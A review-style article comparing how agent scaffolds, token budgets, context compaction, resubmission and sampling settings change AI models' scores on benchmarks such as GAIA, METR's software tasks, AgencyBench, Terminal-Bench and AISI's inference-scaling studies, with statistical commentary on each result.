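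Results on the questions with attached documents hint that the tools mattered. With ReAct, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all ten Level 2 questions with documents correctly on every try, but succeeded on only about 65% of tries on the other Level 2 questions. GPT-5.5 also had a perfect score on the ten, and scored about 73% on the rest. The ReAct loop evidently worked well when the material was provided, so the agents might have struggled more with finding things through the browser. However, ten questions are few, and these may have been easier.

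The differences in behaviour have the same problem. At Level 2 the agents averaged 22.0 tool calls with ReAct, 8.8 with planner-actor-rater and 6.4 with planner-then-executor. ReAct runs also took longer, averaging 151 seconds against 115 and 93. But a browser needs several actions for what a search tool does in one, so these figures don't show that ReAct agents take more unnecessary steps.

Starace also reports that agents recovered more often from a failed tool call in the structured scaffolds. The average recovery rate at Level 2 was 38% with ReAct, 57% with planner-actor-rater and 51% with planner-then-executor. The 57% is an average across four models, including Haiku, whose 100% rate comes from a single run. Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recovered at nearly the same rates with planner-actor-rater as with ReAct. All three did better with planner-then-executor, most clearly Opus 4.7,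 which recovered in 10 of 17 runs compared with 6 of 21, though these samples are also small.

The ruined runs make the size of Opus 4.7's gap uncertain. Partway through the experiment, when an agent failed to fetch a web page, Anthropic's service began to return an error code that its own software library didn't recognise. This affected only Claude models in the two scaffolds with web search. If all 43 of Opus 4.7's ruined planner-actor-rater runs at Level 2 would have failed anyway, the gap is 14 points. The 28-point figure assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest, which is probably too generous. The fault affected 8% of Claude's runs in those scaffolds at Level 1 and 16% at Level 2, so it seems to have been more common on harder questions. None of Opus 4.7's first attempts had the fault, so comparing only first attempts would have avoided the problem, but Starace's analysis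 pools all three.

Starace had planned to turn on the models' built-in reasoning but left it off because the costs were unpredictable. A model that doesn't reason on its own may gain more from a scaffold that makes it write a plan, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use.

Reasoning may also have been on for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has no setting that disables it. Each of its runs used 4,000 to 7,000 tokens that don't belong to any reported category. Starace attributes these to Google's search tool, but they also appear in the ReAct runs, which didn't have that tool, so hidden reasoning is a likelier explanation. If Gemini was reasoning and Claude was not, that might partly explain why Claude gained more from planner-actor-rater.

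### Claude Code and Codex on long software tasks

METR measures most time horizons with ReAct or Triframe, and some readers doubted the results because so much work has gone into Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR checked whether these commercial agents did better. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with its earlier measurements of Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. It ran the commercial agents through the Inspect SWE package with small changes, such as messages showing the agent how many tokens it had left.

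METR compared the time horizons by bootstrapping: it drew many random samples from the results, with replacement, and recalculated the estimates for each one. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is about chance. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe but is well short of statistical significance.

METR therefore couldn't tell the scaffolds apart, but this doesn't show that they are equal. In January 2026, METR had estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (95% interval 170 to 729) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (117 to 480). Much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which would affect both scaffolds similarly. A comparison on the same tasks can therefore be more precise than these intervals suggest, but it could still miss a moderate difference.

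Comparing success rates task by task would probably have detected smaller differences. METR did this when it moved from its old evaluation framework to Inspect. The intervals for o3's estimated time horizon overlapped heavily, at 49 to 171 minutes in the old framework and 39 to 150 in Inspect, but o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better in the old framework when compared task by task. METR thought these models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts.

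To reduce the risk of underrating the commercial agents in the February test, METR read transcripts from tasks on which they had done much worse than its own scaffolds. In some cases the scorer had rejected correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs. This check could only help Claude Code and Codex, but they still didn't outperform METR's scaffolds.

METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 a budget of 16 million, regardless of the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off by the end of its budget, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens. The preliminary estimate barely changed.

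The transcripts contained some characteristic mistakes:

- GPT-5 in Codex often ended with a report to a user who didn't exist, for example offering to commit its changes to version control.
- Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.
- In a task that allowed only a limited number of queries to a function, Claude Opus 4.5 several times spent most of them in a script that didn't print the results.

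Codex and Claude Code are mostly used interactively, with a person who can read a report and ask for changes. METR's tasks have nobody in that role, so when an agent stops to offer further help, its work ends there. METR thought that prompts telling the agents not to give up early might produce moderately better results. The other two mistakes could happen in any scaffold, and METR doesn't say how often they occurred with ReAct.

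METR thought it plausible that a version of GPT-5 trained for coding, such as GPT-5-Codex, would have done better in Codex than GPT-5 did, but doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. An earlier result also makes a large gain seem less likely. In November 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold, but less than an hour in Codex. The task sets weren't identical, so the comparison is rough. Still, the Codex estimate was below 75 minutes, the lower end of the 95% interval for METR's scaffold. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for somewhat different workflows. A simple scaffold with automatic compaction also seemed to do worse than METR's own, which METR had improved over many more rounds.

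### Similar pass rates and very different token counts

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) compared three open-source coding agents on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger relative of Terminal-Bench. OpenCode runs a persistent tool loop, which makes it the closest of the three to ReAct. Goose loads a list of the project's files into the context at the start. OpenHands-SDK can delegate work to subagents, retry failed steps and verify results. Each agent ran once per task with Qwen 3.6 Plus and once with MiniMax M2.5, for a total of 300 runs of up to 15 minutes each.

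| Scaffold | Model | Solved (%) | Tokens per solved task | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48 | 28,142 | 18.0 |
| OpenCode | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 50 | 1,147,740 | 21.7 |
| OpenHands-SDK | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 50 | 841,201 | 26.0 |
| Goose | MiniMax M2.5 | 38 | 36,950 | 25.3 |
| OpenCode | MiniMax M2.5 | 46 | 1,546,977 | 27.5 |
| OpenHands-SDK | MiniMax M2.5 | 46 | 843,286 | 24.2 |

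With the same model, pass rates differ by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds. The largest difference, between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax M2.5, has a 95% interval of 0 to 18 points. (A separate count of failures in the same paper implies slightly lower pass rates and a largest gap of 10 points.) Vats and Golev gave all three agents nearly the same system prompt, which removed one of the usual differences between scaffolds. The gaps might have been larger with the original prompts.

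The token counts differ much more. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, including tokens spent on failed runs. But Goose's count looks too low. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, it used about 13,500 tokens per task over 18 turns, or 750 per turn, while OpenHands-SDK used about 16,000 per turn and OpenCode about 26,000. An agent that resends its instructions, tool descriptions and conversation with every call is very unlikely to use so few.

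Goose reports one token total for input and output combined, and that total probably leaves out much of the repeated input. Vats and Golev list token accounting among the possible causes of the gap, but argue that the ratio holds because Goose does report totals. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK report tokens the same way, so comparing them is more reliable. OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens per solved task as OpenHands-SDK with Qwen 3.6 Plus, and 1.8 times as many with MiniMax M2.5.

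Vats and Golev argue that each scaffold has its own pattern of failures. The evidence is strongest for OpenHands-SDK, which often accepted a wrong solution as finished or ran out of turns. They classified none of the failures by Goose or OpenCode as accepting a wrong solution. Those two agents were more alike, since reasoning errors were the most common type of failure for both. OpenCode ran out of time more often with both models, but it had no turn limit, while the other two agents had a limit of 40.

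OpenHands-SDK also did much better on tasks that required writing a program from scratch, succeeding in 11 of 16 runs (69%) compared with 6 of 16 (38%) for each of the others. The difference may be real, but the runs covered only eight tasks, so it needs a larger test.

### Models in their makers' scaffolds

If developers train models on their own scaffolds, each model should do best in the scaffold its maker provides. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in its own scaffold and in two toolkits for building agents, Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The benchmark consists of long projects, such as building a board game in stages, and scores each task by the share of its criteria that the result meets. The scaffold test used 10 of the benchmark's 32 scenarios.

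| Model | Li and colleagues' scaffold (%) | Claude Agent SDK (%) | OpenAI Agents SDK (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 gained 20.5 points in Anthropic's toolkit, a relative improvement of 40%, and moved from second place, behind GPT-5.2, to a clear first. Li and colleagues describe a general advantage for models in their makers' scaffolds. But GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points in OpenAI's toolkit, far too small a gain to count as evidence on ten scenarios, so the support for a general advantage comes almost entirely from Claude.

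GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2 also scored higher in Anthropic's toolkit, by 10.6 and 8.6 points, although neither is an Anthropic model. Li and colleagues suggest that the toolkit's structured prompts suited these models, or that the models' developers had optimised them for it. The toolkit may also be better for these tasks, though not for every model, since GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking did worse in it than in Li and colleagues' scaffold.

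The paper gives no margins of error for these scores. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, which makes their output vary from run to run. Later tasks in a scenario also build on earlier ones, so one early mistake can lower several scores. The 20.5-point gain may well persist in a larger test, but its size is uncertain, and the smaller differences in the table could easily change sign.

### Why the results differ

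Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Anthropic's scaffolds in several of these comparisons, with very different results. It gained 20.5 points on AgencyBench, showed no detectable gain on METR's tasks, and did far better on CORE-Bench with Claude Code than in its other leaderboard entries. Because the model was the same, the differences must come from the tasks, the scaffolds or the way the researchers compared them.

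The quality of the baseline is one likely factor, since a gap between two scaffolds can come from a weak baseline as well as a strong alternative. METR's preliminary measurements suggested that Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. In its February test, METR therefore compared the commercial agents with whichever of its two scaffolds seemed to suit the model. Li and colleagues used one general-purpose scaffold as the baseline for every model, which left more room for another scaffold to do better because it happened to suit a particular model.

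AgencyBench also resembles the interactive work for which Anthropic built Claude Code. When a result meets less than 60% of the criteria, a language model playing the user tells the agent which criteria it missed and why, and the agent tries again. An agent that stops to report and wait for a reply can therefore continue after feedback, whereas on METR's tasks stopping this way ends the run. This could help explain why Claude did so well on AgencyBench but not at METR, though nobody has tested it by running AgencyBench without the simulated user.

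Tools probably matter more for finding facts on the web, which depends on search, than for software work. An agent can do most software work through a shell, as mini-SWE-agent's high scores on SWE-bench Verified suggest, so extra tools often save effort without making new tasks possible. This would fit the large gaps on GAIA, where ReAct had no search tool, and the small gaps on Terminal-Bench Pro, where every agent worked through a terminal.

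The evidence on whether models do better in scaffolds they were trained with is inconsistent. The gpt-oss models had trouble when an editing tool was missing, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Anthropic's toolkit. Both results suggest that familiarity helps. But GPT-5.1-Codex-Max apparently did much worse in Codex than in METR's scaffold. Familiarity can prevent errors with tools and formats, but it can't make up for a scaffold that suits a different kind of work.

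Sample size also explains some of the apparent conflict. The interval for the gap between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax M2.5 reaches 18 points, so the small gaps on Terminal-Bench Pro are compatible with an effect as large as Gemini 3.1 Pro's 17 points on GAIA. With 50 tasks, Vats and Golev can rule out a difference as large as Claude Opus 4.5's on CORE-Bench, but not a smaller one that would still change the order of models on a leaderboard.

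None of the alternatives is reliably better than ReAct across models, and the best scaffold for one model can be the worst for another. For example, in the GAIA comparison with identical tools, planner-then-executor was the better choice for Gemini 3.1 Pro but a very poor one for Haiku 4.5. METR no longer relies on a fixed default and now chooses a scaffold for each model from candidates that include ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex.

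## Token budgets, context management and repeated attempts

A run that hits a token, turn or time limit usually counts as a failure. Limits can therefore create score gaps between scaffolds, because a slower scaffold gets less done before the limit.

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, measured the effect of time limits on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of Terminal-Bench 2.0. More than half of the failed runs had timed out. With the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, and GPT-5.4 mini about 30 points higher. With limits up to 32 times as long, the first gap closed and the second shrank to 5 points, so most of Codex's advantage came from speed. A run that times out isn't necessarily close to success, though. At the longest limits, few runs timed out except with small models, but some tasks remained unsolved.

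Step limits can also distort comparisons between models. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, asked models to write missing pieces of Django, a Python web framework. SWE-agent-LM-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B further trained on SWE-agent trajectories, solved 39.6% of the 359 tasks in the SWE-agent scaffold with a limit of 10 steps and 63.5% with a limit of 75. It could submit only once, and the scaffold submitted whatever existed when the steps ran out. Without any scaffold, the model solved 66.6% in a single reply to a prompt that contained the relevant file. With 359 tasks, the difference between 63.5% and 66.6% could be due to chance, but the difference between the two step limits is far too large for that.

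The 10-step limit also made the further training look more valuable than it was for this task. With 10 steps, SWE-agent-LM-32B scored 31 points higher than the original Qwen model, which scored 8.6%. Without a scaffold, the two were within 3 points. The training apparently improved the model's use of SWE-agent much more than its ability to write Django code. Shibaev and colleagues didn't run the original model with 75 steps, so it is unclear how much of the gap would have remained.

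### Cumulative success curves

An evaluator can avoid relying on a single limit by reporting a cumulative success curve, the share of runs that have solved their task by the time they have used $t$ tokens. For run $i$, let $s_i$ be 1 if the run ever produces a correct answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens it has used when it first does so. With $N$ runs, the curve is

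$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

where the last term is 1 if the run succeeded within $t$ tokens and 0 otherwise.

Suppose four runs succeed after 0.4, 1.5, 3 and 12 million tokens, and a fifth never does. The success rate is 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 2 million, 60% at 5 million and 80% at 15 million. One set of long runs therefore gives a score for every smaller budget. But an agent that knew it had only a million tokens might work differently and submit sooner, so the scores at small budgets may understate what it could do.

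If scores are still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower bound. A plateau is harder to interpret, because the agent may have stopped before it used its budget. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs* (joelbkr), a post by METR researchers, gives the example of PostTrainBench, in which agents have 10 hours to train a language model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several of OpenAI's Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher.

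### Larger budgets on five benchmarks

The broadest measurements of this kind come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested three Claude Opus models (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three GPT models (5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. All of them ran in the same ReAct-style scaffold in Inspect, with three changes that let them work for longer:

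- Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark.
- Summary compaction started when the context passed 130,000 tokens.
- The model could submit up to 999 answers. After each one, the scaffold invited it to refine the answer or try a different approach. A separate model ended the run if it judged three or more answers in a row to be equivalent.

In half of the runs, the scaffold returned only a confirmation that it had saved the model's answer. In the other half, it reported whether the answer was correct and ended the run if it was. Each model attempted each task five times under each condition, for nearly 24,000 runs in total. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct.

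The five benchmarks were Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields, here without the multiple-choice ones) and HealthBench Hard (medical conversations, which a model grades against physicians' criteria). The agents had no tools for the last two. The table gives the average gain from raising the budget above the level that published evaluations typically use.

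| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with feedback (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
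| HealthBench Hard | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The FrontierMath figures are uncertain because there were only 12 tasks and the gain varied widely between models.

The small gains on the two software benchmarks depend on the starting token budget. Terminal-Bench normally limits time instead of tokens, and the limit varies by task. The models used the 7.3 million tokens shown in the table in 3.3 hours, which is the longest limit, while the median is 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The usual time limits therefore probably lower agents' Terminal-Bench scores more than the table suggests.

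HealthBench scores stopped rising within the usual 16,000 tokens for all six models. But hardly any run came near the 10 million tokens available, because at least 99.5% ended when the model kept giving equivalent answers. The flat curve shows that these models soon ran out of new answers in this scaffold, but it is weak evidence of what they would achieve on a longer piece of medical work with sources to consult. Repetition also ended most of the unsuccessful runs on the other benchmarks. Terminal-Bench was the only one on which many runs used up their budget, 34% without feedback and 13% with it.

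All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, by McFadyen and colleagues' definition. They counted a curve as rising if its slope was at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. That threshold is very low. It amounts to 0.3 points over the last doubling of the budget, which two late successes among the 430 runs per curve would be enough to meet.

### Gains by model generation

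McFadyen and colleagues also examined how newer models improved. They called a task unlocked if a model solved it in at least two runs. Their analysis included AISI's earlier results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks with a 50-million-token budget. Between the oldest and newest models, the estimated share of tasks unlocked rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the capture-the-flag tasks, 25 on Terminal-Bench, 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, 10 on HealthBench and 3.5 on SWE-bench Pro. Newer models also solved their unlocked tasks more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench.

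Token savings were less consistent. The newest models needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on the capture-the-flag tasks that each model had unlocked. They needed about a third fewer on Terminal-Bench and a fifth fewer on SWE-bench Pro, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

AISI concludes that newer models benefit more from additional tokens. The evidence is good on three of the six benchmarks (the capture-the-flag tasks, Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath), where success rose more with each tenfold increase in tokens for newer models than for older ones. The relationship was weak or absent on the other three. Where it holds, a fixed low budget makes progress between model generations look slower than it is.

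### Time horizons and the token cap

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released in November 2025 gained more from the extra budget than older models did.

*More compute, more capability* estimated time horizons at an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimate for the current frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend for frontier models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher budget, so the estimated rate of progress depends on the token budget as well as the models.

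Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are the tasks that determine a long time horizon. AISI compared human time with the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 of its own security tasks. The tokens needed grew roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task twice as long needed about 60% to 100% more. For example, AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

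The direction of this effect is well supported, but the 14-hour figure is less certain. When AISI published an earlier set of horizons, the longest task in its suite of narrow security tasks took 12 hours, so 14 hours is probably an extrapolation. In that earlier analysis, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens. This is hard to reconcile with a frontier horizon of 2 hours at that budget, and suggests that the estimates depend heavily on which models are chosen and how the curve is fitted.

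The effect may also be smaller outside security. METR's preliminary estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, mentioned in the previous section, barely changed when the budget quadrupled.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Some of these gains come from allowing more tries. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of solving a task on each try and the tries are independent. It fails all three of three tries with probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$, so the chance of at least one success is

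$$1 - 0.6^3 = 0.784$$

or 78.4%. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in *k* tries pass@k. It is a much easier standard than τ-bench's pass^k, which requires every try to succeed and would be $0.4^3$, or 6.4%, in this case.

The calculation applies to a single task and can give the wrong answer for a benchmark average. An agent that solves half of the tasks 80% of the time and never solves the rest also averages 40%, but three tries raise its score only to 49.6%. Evaluators therefore estimate pass@k for each task separately and then take the average. If *c* of *n* runs on a task succeeded, the standard estimate is

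$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

which is the chance that *k* runs drawn at random from the *n* include a success.

Several answers within one run aren't independent, because the model still has its earlier reasoning in the context and may repeat the same mistake. If its chance of success is 40% on the first answer but only 20% on the second and 10% on the third, its chance of succeeding within three answers is $1 - 0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.9$, or 56.8%. Feedback can instead make later answers more likely to be right. If an agent has five equally plausible answers, one of which is right, three independent guesses will include the right one 48.8% of the time. If the agent learns that each wrong guess was wrong and rules it out, three guesses will include the right one 60% of the time.

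### Resubmission with and without feedback

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much the success rate rose between the first answer and the last. The table also gives the number of answers needed to reach 90% of that gain.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with feedback (points) | Answers needed without feedback | Answers needed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 | 13 |
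| SWE-bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 | 3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 | 5 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 | 3 |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models got about 24% of the questions right with their first answer. Resubmission raised this to about 33% without feedback and 50% with it. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions so that an agent couldn't try each option in turn. An agent can still guess repeatedly when the answer is, say, a small whole number, so some of the gain may come from guessing.

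The results without feedback also use a lenient measure of success. A run counted as a success if any answer was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-bench Pro, models that reached a correct solution tended to keep it. The score for the last answer better estimates what a user would get from an agent that decides for itself when it has finished.

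### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator can give a fixed number of tokens to one long run or divide them among several short runs that each start from scratch. A long run can build on what it has learned and finish tasks that need many steps, while separate runs are less likely to get stuck on the same bad idea. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run with the whole budget to ten runs with a tenth each, and counted the ten as a success if any solved the task.

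| Benchmark | One run (%) | Ten shorter runs (%) | Total budget at which ten runs did better (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1 | 78.4 | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7 | 60.6 | 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7 | 72.0 | 5–10 million |
| SWE-bench Pro | 67.3 | 70.1 | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5 | 65.3 | 9–10 million |

Separate runs helped most on the two benchmarks without tools, where a short run is enough to produce an answer. On the other benchmarks, each run needed a large budget before adding more runs helped. Newer models gained less from separate runs, and on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run.

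The two large gains are probably exaggerated, because ten runs probably used more tokens than one run, even though both had the same total budget. Most unsuccessful runs on these benchmarks ended early because the model repeated itself, and ten such runs would use far more tokens than one.

Grading errors are a further problem on HealthBench. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if its best score was above about 0.38. They compared the grader, GPT-4o-mini, with two stronger models and found that it scored 17% of the checked answers more than 0.20 too high and 18% more than 0.20 too low. Counting only the best score favors the errors that are too high, so the two kinds don't cancel out as they argue, although they would in an average. An answer that deserved 0.18 would pass with one such error, and the chance of at least one in ten independent gradings is $1 - 0.83^{10}$, or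 84%. The real effect is smaller because the errors clustered on particular tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same grader wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers, so grading errors can't explain the gain there.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, studied much longer runs. They gave Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Kimi Code up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems where a solution can keep improving, such as making a program run faster. They combined the different kinds of score using Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one.

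This scale gives a simple benchmark for independent attempts. If one group has *n* attempts and another has *m*, the best attempt overall is equally likely to be any of them, so the odds that it belongs to the first group are *n* to *m*. The difference in Elo is therefore

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{n}{m}$$

and ten times as many independent attempts always add 400 points. An agent that gains more than this from ten times the tokens is making good use of its earlier work. One that gains less would do better to start again.

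Several agents beat this rate at first, but on the combined results all four fell below it at the largest budgets. On a shape-packing puzzle, Liu and colleagues used the point where the rate drops to choose how to divide 100 million tokens among runs. Three runs beat one long run by 264 Elo points and ten short runs by 355, so the best solution from the three runs should win about 82% of comparisons with the long run and 89% with the short runs. These Elo results come from one puzzle, but the same method also beat both one long run and many short runs on a set of machine-learning tasks. The slowdown came after the first few compactions, and Liu and colleagues suspect poor context management. They didn't vary the compaction method, so other effects of a long run could be responsible.

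### Shortening old tool results

McFadyen and colleagues used compaction in every run, so their study can't show what it contributed either. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, came closer to isolating the effect of context management by running two versions of one scaffold on the same coding tasks. The first kept the full conversation and stopped when it no longer fitted in the context window, as Inspect's `react()` does by default. The second made three changes:

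- Once the context was half full, it shortened old tool results by cutting out the middle. The four newest results stayed complete, and older ones got shorter with age. In one run, a result of 26,684 characters shrank to 512.
- When the model kept repeating a failing command or rereading files without making an edit, the scaffold told it to try something else.
- The scaffold corrected or blocked a few predictable command errors.

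Lewis ran a compressed version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B once per task in each version.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Context window (tokens) | Solved with full history | Solved with the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 169 | 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 169 | 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 169 | 262,144 | 102 | 101 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 316 | 49,152 | 31 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 316 | 262,144 | 101 | 99 |

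In the smallest window, 34 tasks were solved only with the changes and 5 only without them, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Three other models also solved more tasks in this window with the changes. Devstral went from 22 to 53, Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54 and Nemotron from 16 to 25, though Nemotron's gain could be due to chance.

The advantage disappeared when there was plenty of room. In the largest window, fewer than 1% of runs filled the context, and the two versions solved almost the same number of tasks. This is only weak evidence that shortening is harmless, because on SWE-bench Verified the changed version removed just 7% of the tokens per call. The larger window itself also helped more than the changes did. It raised the number solved with the full history from 43 to 102, and the changes recovered about half of that difference. (Lewis ran the windows at different times,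 so this comparison is rough.)

Much of the benefit probably came from being able to continue working. With the smallest context window, the changed version made about twice as many model calls and processed 80.7 million prompt tokens, compared with 37.8 million for the unchanged version. The gains are therefore likely to be smaller for a scaffold that already uses compaction, or for a model with a large context window. The experiment doesn't show how much each of the three changes contributed, or whether this kind of shortening works better than a model-written summary. Lewis had also developed the settings partly on tasks from the same benchmarks.

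### When feedback and large budgets are realistic

How much help an evaluation should allow depends on what the agent would have in real use. Feedback is realistic when the task provides it. An attacker can usually tell whether an exploit has worked, and a mathematician can run a formal proof through a proof checker. A doctor who asks a medical question generally has no answer key. Software falls in between, because an engineer can run the existing tests but not the hidden ones that SWE-bench Pro uses for scoring. An agent that learns it has failed the hidden tests has information that a real user would have to supply.

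The ten attempts in a pass@10 result are much more useful when someone can tell which one worked. On RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, agents can usually see their own score as they work. joelbkr points out that a scaffold could therefore run several attempts and keep the best. Without such a score, the user would have to check all ten attempts. Failed attempts may also have consequences. An intruder who fails nine times may set off an alarm, and an agent that sends nine wrong refunds can't take them back.

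A large token budget can be inexpensive enough to justify. AISI reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. That is little compared with the cost of several hours of an expert's time, so results under a low cap would be a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. For a customer service agent that handles thousands of routine requests, results at small budgets are more relevant.

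The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on the March study, suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high at small budgets because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that can no longer succeed. The budget where it is lowest is sensible for someone who wants results at a good price. An evaluator who wants to find out whether a model can do something dangerous at all needs a larger budget, because the hardest tasks may be solvable only at budgets where the average success is expensive.

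Readers often can't tell which of these conditions a published score reflects. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that report results on their benchmarks, including papers, model announcements and leaderboards. Of these, 69% gave no token budget, 77% gave no time limit, and 46% didn't state how many answers the agent could submit.

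## Reasoning effort, sampling settings and model access

A scaffold sends settings with every model call that control how the model writes its reply. Of these, reasoning effort has the largest measured effects. Raising it took one model from solving almost none of a set of long coding tasks to solving most of them. Discarding earlier reasoning between calls lowered another model's score on one benchmark by 23 points. Changing the temperature, which controls randomness, moved one model's score by 11 to 15 points and barely affected another's.

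### What the settings do

A model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the temperature $T$ determines how these scores become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, it picks the first with probability 73%. That probability rises to 88% at 0.5 and 99.3% at 0.2, and falls to 62% at 2. The formula doesn't work at zero, so at that setting software always picks the highest-scoring token.

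Top-p limits sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. If four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, a top-p of 0.8 keeps the first two and rescales their probabilities to about 71% and 29%. None of the experiments below isolates the effect of top-p.

The maximum output length limits a single reply, usually including its reasoning, whereas a token budget covers the whole run. If a model reaches the output limit while reasoning, the reply contains no tool call, and if it reaches the limit partway through a call, the call is malformed.

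Reasoning effort is usually a label such as "low" or "high", but developers implement these labels differently, so the same label is not the same treatment on different models. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI trained gpt-oss to respond to a keyword in the system prompt, while Qwen3's thinking budget works by interrupting the reasoning. Moonshot AI penalised Kimi K3 during training for exceeding a token budget.

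### Why identical settings give different runs

Every token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. In an agent, a one-word difference between two runs can lead to different commands, which return different output, and from then on the model has different information in each run.

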